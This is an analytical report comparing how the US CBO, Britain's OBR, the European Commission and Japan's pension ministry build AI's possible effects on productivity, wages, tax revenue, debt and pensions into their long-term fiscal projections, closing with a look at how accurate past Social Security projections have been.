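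BABL AI's *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds* summarises two main ways AI could affect the federal budget. The first is AI's spread through the economy. Higher productivity could raise profits and wages, and so tax revenue, but firms' initial spending on AI could temporarily reduce their taxable income. Workers who lost their jobs to AI could also draw more on federal support. The second is the government's own use of AI, which could make Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security cheaper to run and help officials detect improper payments. Fraudsters could use the same technology against those programmes.

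Little of this is visible in the baseline apart from the TFP adjustment. Unemployment returns to normal, and labor force participation declines because of demographics. The revenue projections also show no sign of income shifting from workers to owners of capital. Such a shift would probably lower payroll taxes and raise corporate income taxes relative to GDP, but CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects payroll taxes at 5.7 percent of GDP in both 2026 and 2036, and a slight fall in corporate income taxes from 1.3 to 1.2 percent.

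In the same 2024 report, CBO wrote that AI could transform society as the steam engine and electrification did. British productivity barely grew in the early decades of steam, so the comparison supports a small effect in the first decade, like CBO's 0.1 percentage points. It possibly also supports a much larger effect in later years, for which CBO has published no number.

### Half a point faster or slower

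CBO also publishes scenarios in which TFP grows half a percentage point a year faster or slower than in the baseline for 30 years. In the 2025 edition, *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, debt reaches 156 percent of GDP in 2055 in the baseline and 113 percent with faster growth. The calculation would be the same whatever made TFP grow faster, though the Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) presents the lower figure as the result of an AI boom. In the 2023 edition, CBO put debt in 2053 at 137 percent of GDP with faster growth and 228 percent with slower growth.

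Scaling down the 2025 result gives a rough estimate of how much CBO's own AI assumption lowers projected debt. If half a point of additional growth lowers debt by 43 percent of GDP, 0.1 points sustained for 30 years would lower it by about 9 percent of GDP. The baseline rose by more than that in a year, from 156 percent in 2055 to 175 percent in 2056.

Interest rates respond to growth in these scenarios, unlike in the OBR's. The American Action Forum reports that in the 2024 edition, slower TFP growth leaves output about 14 percent below the baseline in 2054, or about half a percentage point less growth a year. Interest rates are also half a point lower. Because the two move together, r minus g hardly changes in the long run. Faster growth still shrinks existing debt a little relative to output in the meantime, because the government pays the higher rate on old debt only when it replaces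 maturing bonds.

Most of the improvement must therefore come through the primary deficit, which makes CBO's treatment of taxes and spending important. Dynan and colleagues set out what happens when growth is faster:

| Part of the budget | CBO's treatment |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Grows slightly faster than GDP as people move into higher tax brackets, adding 0.14 percent of GDP after 30 years |
| Social Security | New retirees' benefits rise with wages, but existing retirees' benefits follow prices |
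| Medicare | Spending stays the same for ten years, then spending per person rises with GDP per person |
| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Similar to Medicare, but fewer people are poor enough to qualify |
| Health insurance subsidies, food aid, veterans' benefits and other mandatory programmes | Spending does not change |
| Defence and other discretionary spending | Spending does not change |

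The last row is the most questionable. With faster growth, discretionary spending falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.0 percent in 2056, because Congress spends the same amount in a much larger economy. In CBO's baseline, by contrast, discretionary spending rises with inflation for ten years and then, after a transition, grows in line with GDP. Dynan and colleagues apply that rule to the faster-growth case and get 4.5 percent. They point out that neither defence nor other discretionary spending has shown any trend relative to GDP in recent decades. Some of the debt reduction in CBO's scenario therefore comes from assuming that Congress would not spend any of the extra income on these programmes, which seems unlikely during a boom.

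### Too low, or too early?

Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's co-authors, would assume "a bigger boost" from AI than 0.1 points, the Columbia Gorge News reports. But he doesn't think anyone can know the real number, and he considers the uncertainty more important for policy than the choice of growth rate.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, expects growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If AI caused even half of that increase, its effect would be about five times what CBO assumes. Furman estimates that AI has contributed much less so far, perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. He thinks that only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, and expects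 large gains as the others catch up, even if the models stop improving. CBO concludes from the same slow adoption that the gains will be modest for a decade.

Evidence on productivity so far supports CBO's caution. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small, and they attribute the recent pickup in that growth mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

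Some critics think it is premature to include even a 0.1-point AI effect. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that output per hour has risen because firms kept output growing at its earlier pace while adding far less labour. Firms had kept more workers than they needed after the pandemic, so they could later produce more without hiring. 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese digest of the CSIS article, reports some of the evidence. The San Francisco Fed estimates that TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by 2.5 percent. Across industries, labour hoarding during the pandemic helped explain productivity gains, but none of six measures of AI exposure did.

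One year of adjusted TFP is weak evidence because the series is volatile, but the industry comparison is stronger. It suggests that CBO would be wrong to treat the recent boom as the start of an AI trend, but an assumption of 0.1 points hardly does that. According to 虎嗅网, each 0.1-point change in productivity growth moves ten-year deficits by about $300 billion, and federal borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher if the post-pandemic adjustment comes to an end. Productivity growth would have to fall about 0.7 points short of the baseline to add that much. Removing AI from the baseline would add only about a seventh as much, or a little over 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) gives for 2027 to 2036.

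Past productivity data also cannot settle the disagreement with Elmendorf and Furman, which is about how fast AI's effect will grow. Part of that disagreement may arise because CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which a small chance of a very large effect barely moves. Suppose CBO saw an 80 percent chance that AI would add 0.1 points a year and a 20 percent chance that it would add a full point. The median would be 0.1, but the average would be 0.28. Congress can't tell from the published figure alone whether CBO considers a much larger effect very unlikely or only less likely than a small one.

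## Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility: 50-year scenarios and a falling labour share

Britain's OBR publishes a range for AI's effect on growth, whereas CBO publishes a single number. In July 2026 the OBR also estimated what would happen to tax revenue if AI halved the share of GDP that goes to wages. None of its scenarios shows AI both raising growth and shifting income away from workers.

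### Where the baseline's growth comes from

In the OBR's baseline, growth in output per hour averages 1.4 percent a year. It rises from 1.0 percent in 2030-31, when the agency's five-year forecast ends, to 1.5 percent ten years later. TFP growth rises from 0.8 to 1.0 percent over the same period, which the agency attributes to the fading effects of Brexit and a growing effect from AI, though it does not say how much comes from each. Most of the remaining growth in output per hour comes from business investment, which eventually adds 0.4 percentage points a year. Public investment adds between 0.1 and 0.2.

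The 2026 report is the first in which the OBR projects the capital stock, which lets it separate the direct effect of a new technology from the effect of the investment that follows. The OBR assumes that private capital gradually converges to a fixed share of output, while public capital depends on planned government investment and how quickly old assets go out of use. When TFP growth picks up, output rises and firms have to invest more to keep their capital in proportion. Business investment climbs to just over 11 percent of GDP while TFP growth is rising, then settles at about 10.5 percent.

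A fixed ratio of capital to output is a better assumption for technology that makes workers and equipment more productive than for AI that replaces workers, because firms replacing workers might for decades add computing capacity faster than output grows. AI chips also become obsolete much sooner than buildings do, so firms would have to invest more just to maintain their existing stock.

The OBR uses a cohort model to project the number of workers. To project how many 66-year-olds will be in the labour force in 2040, such a model starts with the same generation at 65 and applies the rates at which people have recently joined or left the labour force at that age. The OBR then adjusts for increases in the state pension age. It projects that participation among people aged 65 to 69 will rise from under 30 percent in 2025 to nearly 45 percent by the mid-2040s. This rise roughly offsets the effect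 of an ageing population for 30 years, so overall participation stays near 64 percent until 2055, then falls to about 61 percent by 2075.

The projection therefore depends on employers wanting many more workers in their late sixties. The model also cannot show AI reducing the number of jobs, because jobseekers count as labour force participants and the OBR holds unemployment constant.

### How much growth the OBR expects from AI

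In *Forecasting productivity*, a November 2025 briefing paper, the OBR gave a central estimate that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. It also considered alternatives from under 0.1 to 0.8 points. Estimates differ partly because economists disagree about how many tasks AI will affect. The OBR's own figures suggest that AI could substitute for about 10 percent of the British labour force within ten years and complement the work of another 30 percent.

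After ten years, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI under the central estimate, and about 8 percent higher under the highest. CBO expects AI to raise US output by 1 percent over a similar period. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR expected most of Britain's gains in the second half of the decade.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's October 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook*, published with the Budget, still has AI adding 0.2 points a year by the end of the five-year forecast and leaves TFP growth in 2030 at 0.8 percent. Adoption has been fairly quick. In September 2026, 30 percent of businesses reported using at least one type of AI, up from 15 percent two years earlier. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that has reorganised around it.

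The difference between the central estimate and the higher ones could substantially change borrowing even within five years. The Office for Budget Responsibility cites an earlier calculation that an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth would reduce borrowing in 2030-31 by about £50 billion. It forecasts borrowing of £67 billion that year. If AI added 0.7 points a year from the start, instead of 0.2, most of the deficit would disappear.

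### Faster and slower productivity growth

In the OBR's 50-year projection, the higher-productivity scenario uses average TFP growth from the three decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and the lower one uses the average since 2009.

| | Lower | Baseline | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run TFP growth (% a year) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| GDP in 2075-76 compared with the baseline | 35% lower | – | 17% higher |
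| Primary deficit in 2075-76 (% of GDP) | 23 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Debt in 2075-76 (% of GDP) | rises almost 2½ times as fast as in the baseline | 300 | 180 |
| Fiscal gap, for debt of 95% of GDP (% of GDP) | 8.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

In the higher scenario, TFP grows 0.3 percentage points a year faster, which leads firms and the government to invest more. That investment adds another 0.1 points, so output per hour grows about 0.4 points a year faster. In the lower scenario, output per hour grows about 1.2 points a year more slowly, according to the OBR, although a 35 percent loss of GDP by 2075-76 implies an average closer to 1 point.

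The effect on debt comes mostly from how the OBR projects spending. It assumes that public sector pay, pensions and other benefits rise with average earnings, that public investment rises with GDP, and that all other spending stays at its baseline level in real terms. If this other spending were 10 percent of GDP in the baseline, the same amount would be 8.5 percent of GDP in an economy 17 percent larger and 15.4 percent in one 35 percent smaller. Total primary spending in 2075-76 is about 5 percent of GDP below the baseline in the higher scenario and 16 percent above it in the lower one.

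The OBR says the higher scenario is probably an upper bound on the budget gains from faster productivity growth. Outside major shocks, post-war governments kept spending at about 35 to 45 percent of GDP even when growth was fast, so they spent much of the additional income. The lower scenario is extreme in the other direction, because it assumes governments stick to their spending plans for decades without the revenue to pay for them.

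When total primary spending instead keeps its baseline share of GDP, only a small fall in debt remains, and most of it would disappear if interest rates rose with growth. The OBR has a model that could test this. It simulates how much households of different ages choose to work and save, and finds the interest rate at which saving matches investment. In July the OBR used it to estimate that debt of 300 percent of GDP would raise interest rates by 2.2 percentage points, but did not use it to estimate the effect of faster productivity growth.

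### Is the upside big enough for AI?

The OBR cites a larger long-term effect from AI as one reason for including the higher-productivity scenario. Yet that scenario adds only 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, half the agency's highest estimate of AI's effect.

A fairer comparison allows for the AI effect already in the baseline. If that effect is about 0.2 percentage points a year, the highest estimate would add another 0.6. Over ten years, the longest period the estimates cover, that would raise GDP by about 6 percent, much less than the scenario's 17 percent. Reaching 17 percent would take about 26 years, and if the effect lasted until 2075-76, GDP would be about 30 percent above the baseline. The scenario is therefore large enough to cover a ten-year AI boom but not one that lasts as long as the projection. The OBR has not published an estimate of how long an AI effect would last.

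The OBR considered using a period of faster growth, 1946 to 1973, when British output per hour rose by about 3.75 percent a year. It decided against this because the country was then rebuilding after the war, adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere, and benefiting from an unusually favourable international environment. These are good reasons not to expect a repeat of the 1950s, but weaker reasons to assume a limit on growth from a new technology, because that growth would have different causes.

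The range is also lopsided, with TFP growth 0.8 percentage points below the baseline in the lower scenario and only 0.3 points above it in the upper one. The lower figure may soon change, because British statisticians revised their figures for hours worked after the agency had finalised its October forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility says the new data suggest that output per hour has been higher than it thought. If the revision also raises TFP growth since 2009, the lower scenario will need a higher growth rate.

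### Productivity inside the health service

Another OBR scenario could be just as relevant to AI, although the agency does not present it that way. In the baseline, public health spending rises from 8 percent of GDP in 2030-31 to 13 percent in 2075-76. Part of the increase comes from ageing and part from other cost pressures, which arise largely because productivity grows more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy. Hospitals must compete for staff with employers whose productivity is rising faster, so the cost of treating each patient goes up.

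Without those additional pressures, health spending would reach only about 9 percent of GDP. Debt would be about 190 percent of GDP in 2075-76 and the fiscal gap would be 1.8 percent, both almost the same as in the higher-productivity scenario. The OBR says this could happen if technology raised productivity in health care or if governments held costs down for decades.

The fiscal effect of AI therefore depends on which sectors become more productive, as well as by how much. If AI made doctors and nurses much more productive, it could reduce debt by over 100 percent of GDP, even without much faster growth elsewhere. If it transformed software and finance but barely changed hospitals, rising wages in the rest of the economy would push up health costs and worsen the pressures in the baseline. Even if hospitals did become more productive, governments might not save money, because they could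 use the gains to treat more people.

### What happens if wages fall to half their share

The OBR holds the labour share constant in its projections. The share has been about 55 percent of GDP since the mid-1980s, while computers and the internet spread. That figure includes employers' social contributions and the income of the self-employed. Wages and salaries alone are about 40 percent of GDP.

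The OBR uses a framework from the economist Daron Acemoglu to explain why AI might change this. If AI takes over tasks that people used to do, the income from those tasks goes mainly to the AI's owners. If it helps people do their work better, wages and profits both rise, so the labour share could move either way. AI could also create new tasks for people, which would raise the labour share if those tasks needed a lot of labour. The OBR thinks the net effect is unclear. It cites an argument by Drozd and Tavares that AI could break the historical pattern because earlier technologies mostly automated work that was already heavily mechanised.

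In its scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 percent in 2075-76, and profits rise by the same amount. The OBR puts the average effective tax rate at 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits, which gives:

revenue lost = 20 percent of GDP × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8 percent of GDP

The government loses 9.2 percent of GDP in taxes on wages and gains 5.4 percent in taxes on profits. Total tax falls from about 38 percent of GDP to under 35 percent. Few researchers consider a bigger fall in the labour share than this, although the OBR notes that Korinek and Lockwood do.

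The 46 percent rate looks too high. The OBR projects that income tax and National Insurance, the British payroll tax, will together raise about 18.7 percent of GDP in 2030-31. If wages are 40 percent of GDP, that revenue equals 47 percent of wages, so the agency seems to have divided all the revenue from both taxes by wages alone. But pensioners, the self-employed and investors also pay income tax, and their payments would not necessarily fall with wages. If a fifth of income tax came from other income, the rate on wages would be about 41 percent and the revenue loss about 2.8 percent of GDP.

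The assumed tax rate on profits could instead be too high. The OBR assumes that existing taxes would capture the new profits, but acknowledges that some of the gains could go to companies offshore or to parts of the economy that are hard to tax. The loss would be 6.5 percent of GDP if half of the new profits escaped tax, and 9.2 percent if all of them did. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about where AI companies report their profits, which Britain only partly controls.

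### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The scenario covers only tax revenue, not spending or debt. The effect on spending would depend heavily on why the wage share fell. The OBR allows that the cause could be large job losses or a shift in bargaining power towards employers, but it does not model the two separately.

Suppose everyone kept their job but pay lagged behind output. Halving the wage share over 45 years would cancel almost all the growth in real pay, so an hour's work in 2075-76 would buy about as much as it did in 2030-31. Benefits that follow earnings would only keep up with prices. The OBR has separately estimated that linking benefits other than the state pension to prices would reduce their cost from about 6 to about 3 percent of GDP. In theory, that would offset most of the lost revenue. But the poorest households' living standards would not improve for 45 years while GDP almost doubled,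 and more working families would probably need help.

If instead pay kept up with output per hour but half of all work disappeared, benefits would keep rising with the earnings of people who still had jobs, and far more people would claim them. The budget would lose the same revenue without any of the savings. Unchanged GDP is also a strange assumption in this case, because half as many hours could produce the same GDP only if output per hour doubled. If even some of the displaced workers then found other jobs, GDP would be higher.

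If the revenue loss grew steadily to 3.8 percent of GDP and interest rates stayed at their baseline level, it would add more than 90 percent of GDP to debt by 2075-76, before counting any change in benefits. That is about three-quarters of the reduction in debt in the higher-productivity scenario.

The OBR warns that a shift from wages to profits could accompany faster growth from AI, but gives no figures for the combination. Adding the revenue loss to its productivity results gives a rough idea:

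| Primary deficit in 2075-76 (% of GDP) | Wage share unchanged | Wage share halved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Higher productivity, part of spending fixed in real terms | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Higher productivity, all spending keeps its share of GDP | 7.3 | 11.1 |

With restrained spending, the budget would still be slightly better than in the baseline. If governments spent the proceeds of growth as they have in the past, the budget would be much worse, even though the country would be 17 percent richer. The table leaves out any savings from earnings-linked benefits and any cost of higher unemployment.

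The OBR also assumes constant tax rates, in line with its convention of unchanged policy, though rates are unlikely to stay constant over 45 years. It notes that some researchers have proposed higher taxes on consumption or wealth, or new taxes on AI use.

In its October forecast, the Office for Budget Responsibility already expects real pay to grow slightly more slowly than output per worker, because it expects firms to rebuild their profit margins, for reasons unrelated to AI. It forecasts real pay growth of about half a percent a year by 2030.

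### Higher unemployment

On the risk that AI causes lasting unemployment, the July report refers readers to unemployment scenarios in the March 2026 edition of the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). The October edition summarises the results. If unemployment peaked at around 7 percent, borrowing would be on average £20 billion a year higher than in the central forecast. If unemployment returned to its normal rate two years earlier than expected, borrowing would be £16 billion a year lower.

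£20 billion is about 0.6 percent of GDP, much less than the loss in the labour share scenario. But these figures cover five years, and unemployment falls after peaking at 7 percent. If AI permanently replaced workers and 0.6 percent of GDP were lost every year from 2031-32, debt would be about 30 percent of GDP higher by 2075-76, at the long-run interest and growth rates in the OBR's baseline. Unemployment that stayed at 7 percent would probably add more, because the £20 billion average includes years when unemployment was below its peak.

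## The European Union and Japan: one convergence rule and several growth cases

Britain's OBR and the American agencies each project one central path for a single economy. The European Commission does this for 27 economies and applies the same convergence rule to all of them. Japan's pension ministry publishes four growth cases without choosing a central one, and calculates the pension that could be paid under each.

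### A common destination for 27 countries

Every three years the European Commission publishes the Ageing Report, which projects what each member state will spend on pensions, health care, long-term care and education. These projections affect current budgets because, under the EU's fiscal rules, projected ageing costs help determine how much governments must tighten. The latest complete edition runs to 2070, and the Commission's *2024 Ageing Report. Underlying Assumptions and Projection Methodologies* (2023) explains where its growth rates come from.

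Up to 2032, the Commission uses the EU's standard ten-year method for estimating potential output. After that, every country moves towards the same rate of TFP growth. Countries with above-average GDP per person, such as Germany and Sweden, reach 1.0 percent in 2040 and 0.9 percent in 2048. The Commission allows faster TFP growth, of up to 1.5 percent, in poorer countries while they catch up. From 2048, every country's rate moves in a straight line to 0.8 percent in 2070.

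Capital eventually grows as fast as output in this model, and the labour share stays at 0.65, so the long-run rate is:

growth of output per hour = TFP growth / labour share = 0.8 / 0.65 = 1.2 percent

The Commission does not test a case in which AI lowers the labour share. If the share fell to 0.5, the same formula would give 1.6 percent, because capital would contribute more to growth. But wages, which fund most public pensions, would be a much smaller part of GDP.

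The European Commission projects participation with a cohort model, as the OBR does, and allows for recent pension reforms. Rising employment rates add about 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth, but the shrinking share of people of working age subtracts 0.2. Total hours worked fall by about 0.3 percent a year from 2030 to 2070, or 11 percent in total, so all the growth comes from productivity. As in Britain, AI would affect the participation figures only after it had changed how often people join or leave work.

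### Faster growth without AI

The convergence rule raises projected growth in output per hour across the EU from 1.1 percent a year in the period to 2030 to 1.7 percent in the 2040s. Poorer countries have room to speed up because they can adopt methods that richer ones already use, but little besides the rule explains the acceleration projected for France, where TFP growth rises from zero in the 2020s to 0.9 percent in the 2040s. The European Commission acknowledges that growth could be lower than projected, especially in the medium term.

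Its chapter on productivity does not mention AI, yet the projected acceleration of 0.6 points is three times the OBR's central estimate of what AI will add in Britain. If AI does speed up European growth in the 2030s, it will be hard to tell whether the gain adds to the baseline or is part of the acceleration the baseline already assumes.

The Commission also tests a higher and a lower path for TFP:

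| | Lower | Baseline | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth in 2070 (% a year) | 0.6 (0.7 in poorer countries) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Long-run growth of output per hour (% a year) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Average EU GDP growth, 2022–2070 (% a year) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The long-run productivity range is 0.6 percentage points wide, the same as the range between the Trustees' three alternatives. The higher path is also less optimistic than it looks, because for the richer countries it is identical to the baseline until 2040, when TFP growth reaches 1.0 percent in both. After that, growth stays at 1.0 percent in the higher case but slows in the baseline.

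By 2070, output per hour in a richer country would therefore be only about 6 percent above the baseline in the higher case and about 10 percent below it in the lower case. The OBR's highest estimate of AI's effect would add 8 percent in a decade. The Commission's range does not include an AI boom in the 2030s.

In these tests, the Commission changes TFP growth, lets investment respond and keeps hours worked the same. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters, but it works less well for AI, which could raise productivity, reduce employment and lower the labour share at the same time. Adding up the results of separate tests would miss how these changes interact.

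The next edition of the European Commission's Ageing Report will extend the projections to 2080. *2027 Ageing Report. Underlying Assumptions & Projection Methodologies* (2026) came out in November, and the spending projections will follow in spring 2027. According to the Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026), the EU's population will peak at 453 million in 2029 and fall to 445 million by 2050. The Commission expects more women and older people to work, but not enough to make up for the decline in the working-age population.

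### Japan's four cases

Japan reviews its public pensions at least once every five years, looking about 100 years ahead. Until 2004, these reviews calculated the contributions needed to pay for the promised benefits. A reform that year capped contributions, now 18.3 percent of pay for employees and their employers combined, and let benefits adjust instead. The reviews therefore now mainly project the size of the pension, whereas the US Social Security Trustees report a funding shortfall.

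The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare measures the pension by a replacement ratio, which is a couple's starting pension divided by the average take-home pay of working men. The ministry assumes that the husband earned the average wage for 40 years and the wife was his dependant. In 2024 this couple received ¥226,000 a month, or 61.2 percent of that pay. The ministry's *Outline of 2024 Actuarial Valuation, Reform Options, and Pension Distribution Projections* projects the ratio in four cases, whose names the table shortens.

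| | Higher growth | Sustainable growth | Past 30-year trends | Zero growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth (% a year) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Real wage growth (% a year) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Return on reserves above wage growth (points) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Men aged 65–69 in the labour force in 2040 (%) | 80.8 | 80.8 | 74.3 | 63.2 |
| Women aged 65–69 in the labour force in 2040 (%) | 64.6 | 64.6 | 56.0 | 42.5 |
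| Real GDP growth over 30 years from 2034 (% a year) | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Final replacement ratio (%) | 56.9 | 57.6 | 50.4 | 33–37 |
| Year benefits stop adjusting | 2039 | 2037 | 2057 | Reserve runs out in 2059 |

All four TFP growth rates come from Japan's record. The highest is the average for 1980 to 1999, before deflation set in, and the next is the average for 1980 to 2020. The third is a rate that Japan exceeded about 80 percent of the time over the past 30 years, and the fourth is the lowest rate in that period. The range is 1.2 percentage points wide, three times the Commission's, but it includes no rate above Japan's average for the 1980s and 1990s.

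None of the four cases has participation falling either. The zero-growth case keeps participation rates at their 2022 level, and the other three raise them. The ministry also assumes that real wages grow in line with productivity, so none of the cases includes a lasting fall in the labour share.

The fastest growth doesn't produce the highest ratio. Pensions for new retirees are linked to wages, so faster wage growth raises the cost of pensions along with contributions. A high return on the reserves relative to wage growth raises the ratio more, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare assumes a smaller margin between the two in the higher-growth case. Faster growth still makes pensioners better off, because a similar share of a higher wage buys more.

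This matters for AI because returns on capital could rise while wages stagnate. Japan's pension reserves, ¥291 trillion in March 2024, would then gain. But according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, reserves cover only about 10 percent of the long-run cost of pensions, while contributions cover 70 percent and taxes 20 percent. The replacement ratio could also remain stable while pensions and wages both fell far behind GDP, so the ratio alone would not show that loss.

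### How benefits adjust automatically

The 2004 reform slows the growth of pensions until the system can balance its books over the next century. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gives the rule as:

increase in new pensions = wage growth − adjustment

increase in existing pensions = price inflation − adjustment

adjustment = rate of decline in the number of people covered + 0.3 points for longer lives

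In the sustainable-growth case, nominal wages rise by about 3.5 percent a year and prices by 2.0 percent. The adjustment in 2035 is 1.1 points, so new basic pensions would rise by about 2.4 percent and existing ones by 0.9 percent. Earnings-related pensions need no further adjustment in this case.

The rule has a floor that prevents the adjustment from making a pension smaller in yen than it was the year before. In the zero-growth case, prices rise by only 0.4 percent a year, so most of the adjustment is postponed. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare projects that the postponed adjustment will reach 21.7 percent by 2059, when the reserve behind the basic pension runs out. Contributions and taxes could then support a ratio of only 33 to 37 percent. If the government abolished the floor, the ratio would settle at 45.3 percent.

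The mechanism therefore works worst when the economy is weak. Deflation blocked it for a decade after the reform, and the government has applied it in only six years, first in 2015. It would work as designed if AI raised wages and left inflation positive, but AI that held down wages or prices could block it again.

Job losses would cause a different problem because they would reduce revenue but hardly change the number of people covered. The adjustment depends on how many people the whole pension system covers, including the unemployed. Someone who loses a job usually moves from the employees' scheme, where contributions rise with pay, to the basic scheme, where the contribution is a small flat amount.

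The ministry's scenarios show how large this gap can be. Between the highest and lowest participation scenarios, the number of people in the employees' scheme in 2040 falls by 14 percent, from 47.1 to 40.5 million. The total number covered falls by only 4 percent, and the yearly adjustment rises from 1.3 to 1.5 points. Most of the remaining shortfall would have to be covered by continuing the adjustment for more years.

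The law limits this adjustment. If the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare expects the ratio to drop below 50 percent before the next review, the government must consider ending the adjustment and must rethink both benefits and contributions. The ministry expects a ratio of 59.4 to 60.3 percent in 2029, so the rule does not apply yet. Even if a future review projected that AI would push the ratio down to 40 percent in 2050, the law would not require a response until the mid-2040s.

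Results can also change a lot between reviews. From the 2019 review to the 2024 one, the projected ratio rose from 51.9 to 57.6 percent in one pair of roughly comparable cases and from 44.5 to 50.4 percent in another. Real wages had grown more slowly than in both of the 2019 cases the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare used for comparison. But the employees' scheme had about 2.6 million more members than expected, because more women and older people were working, and the reserves were ¥70 trillion larger. A large fall in employment could reverse much of that improvement.

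### Which design could take in an AI case?

Japan's projections could account for transformative AI more easily than the EU's. Each of the four existing cases combines assumptions about productivity, workforce participation, wages and investment returns, so the ministry could add a fifth case without changing its method. But the existing cases pair fast productivity growth with high participation and slow growth with low participation, while an AI case might need to combine fast productivity growth with falling employment.

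The Commission could raise its common TFP rate, but its projections would then give every country the same gain from AI, however slowly its firms adopted the technology. A committee of officials from the member states also has to approve the assumptions. This makes a speculative case harder to add, but it also prevents any government from making its pensions look affordable by choosing its own long-run growth rate. However, a single agreed rate with a narrow range around it makes the future look much better understood than it is.

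Japan's approach has the opposite weakness, because people can choose the case that suits them. Supporters of the current system can point out that the ratio stays above 50 percent in three of the four cases. But in the past-trends case it exceeds 50 percent by only 0.4 percentage points, and lower fertility, lower immigration or longer lives would each be enough to bring it below 48 percent.

Wataru Suzuki (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2024 Actuarial Valuation*, argues that even this case is too optimistic. He attributes about 40 percent of its improvement to favourable assumptions about immigration and investment returns. He calls the 1.7-point margin between returns and wage growth arbitrarily high, and thinks it unrealistic to expect governments to carry out the adjustment as planned until 2057. The margin does look generous, since it is the same as in the sustainable-growth case, which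 assumes a much stronger economy.

小川 (2024), in *年金改革 2025 シリーズ 「財政検証の前提（2）」*, points out that the 2024 review was also the first to name the cases. He repeats the official advice to consult several cases and interpret them broadly. But a name like "Transferring to a Sustainable Growth-Oriented Economic Stage" sounds more like a government goal than one of four possibilities.

When the ministry estimates the effect of expanding the employees' scheme to more part-time workers, it uses only the two middle growth cases. If it added an AI case but left it out of these estimates, legislators would still choose reforms without an estimate of how those reforms would perform under transformative AI.

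## How accurate past projections have been

Most of the growth assumptions described so far are averages of past growth. An average works well while growth stays near it, so periods when growth moved away from the average are a more useful test of official projections. The best documented of these few episodes are the history of Social Security since its last major reform, the American productivity boom of 1995 to 2005, and the British stagnation that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

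Agencies deliberately hold policy fixed in their projections, so a new law can make a projection wrong even when the agency made no forecasting error. Evaluators therefore try to separate the effects of legislation from those of mistaken assumptions, but this is difficult.

### Social Security since 1983

In 1977, Congress thought it had fixed Social Security's finances for about 50 years. By 1980, the program's Trustees were warning that the retirement fund would be unable to pay full benefits by early 1982 (Huston 2023, *Social Security*). The Congressional Budget Office had expected the funds to hold 35 percent of a year's spending by 1983, and later called the economic outlook behind that figure overly optimistic. That outlook came four years into a slowdown in productivity growth. According to the Social Security Administration, output per hour grew by 2.64 percent a year from 1969 to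 1973, but by only 1.06 percent a year from 1973 to 1979.

The 1983 reform has lasted much longer, partly because Congress used pessimistic assumptions for the first few years. At the time, the Trustees expected the reserve to run out in the mid-2050s, according to *Methodologies in Fiscal, Economic, and Health Spending Projections*, a presentation Goss gave in 2023 as Social Security's chief actuary. The Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* cites an October 1983 projection that the reserve would peak at $21 trillion in 2045. The Trustees now expect the reserve to run out in the third quarter of 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). That is about 20 years earlier than they projected in 1983, though still 51 years after the reform.

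The 75-year actuarial balance has gone from a surplus of 0.02 percent of taxable payroll to a deficit of 4.42 percent. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter 2026) breaks down this deterioration by cause.

| Cause | Change since the 1983 report (% of payroll) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the 75-year window | −2.51 | 56 |
| Economic data and assumptions | −0.90 | 20 |
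| Demographic data and assumptions | −0.51 | 12 |
| Disability data and assumptions | −0.31 | 7 |
| Legislation and regulation | −0.26 | 6 |
| Methods and programme data | +0.05 | −1 |
| Total | −4.44 | 100 |

The largest item comes from moving the 75-year window forward each year, which would have worsened the balance even if every assumption had come true. Each move drops a year that has passed and adds one at the far end, when an older population makes the annual deficit large.

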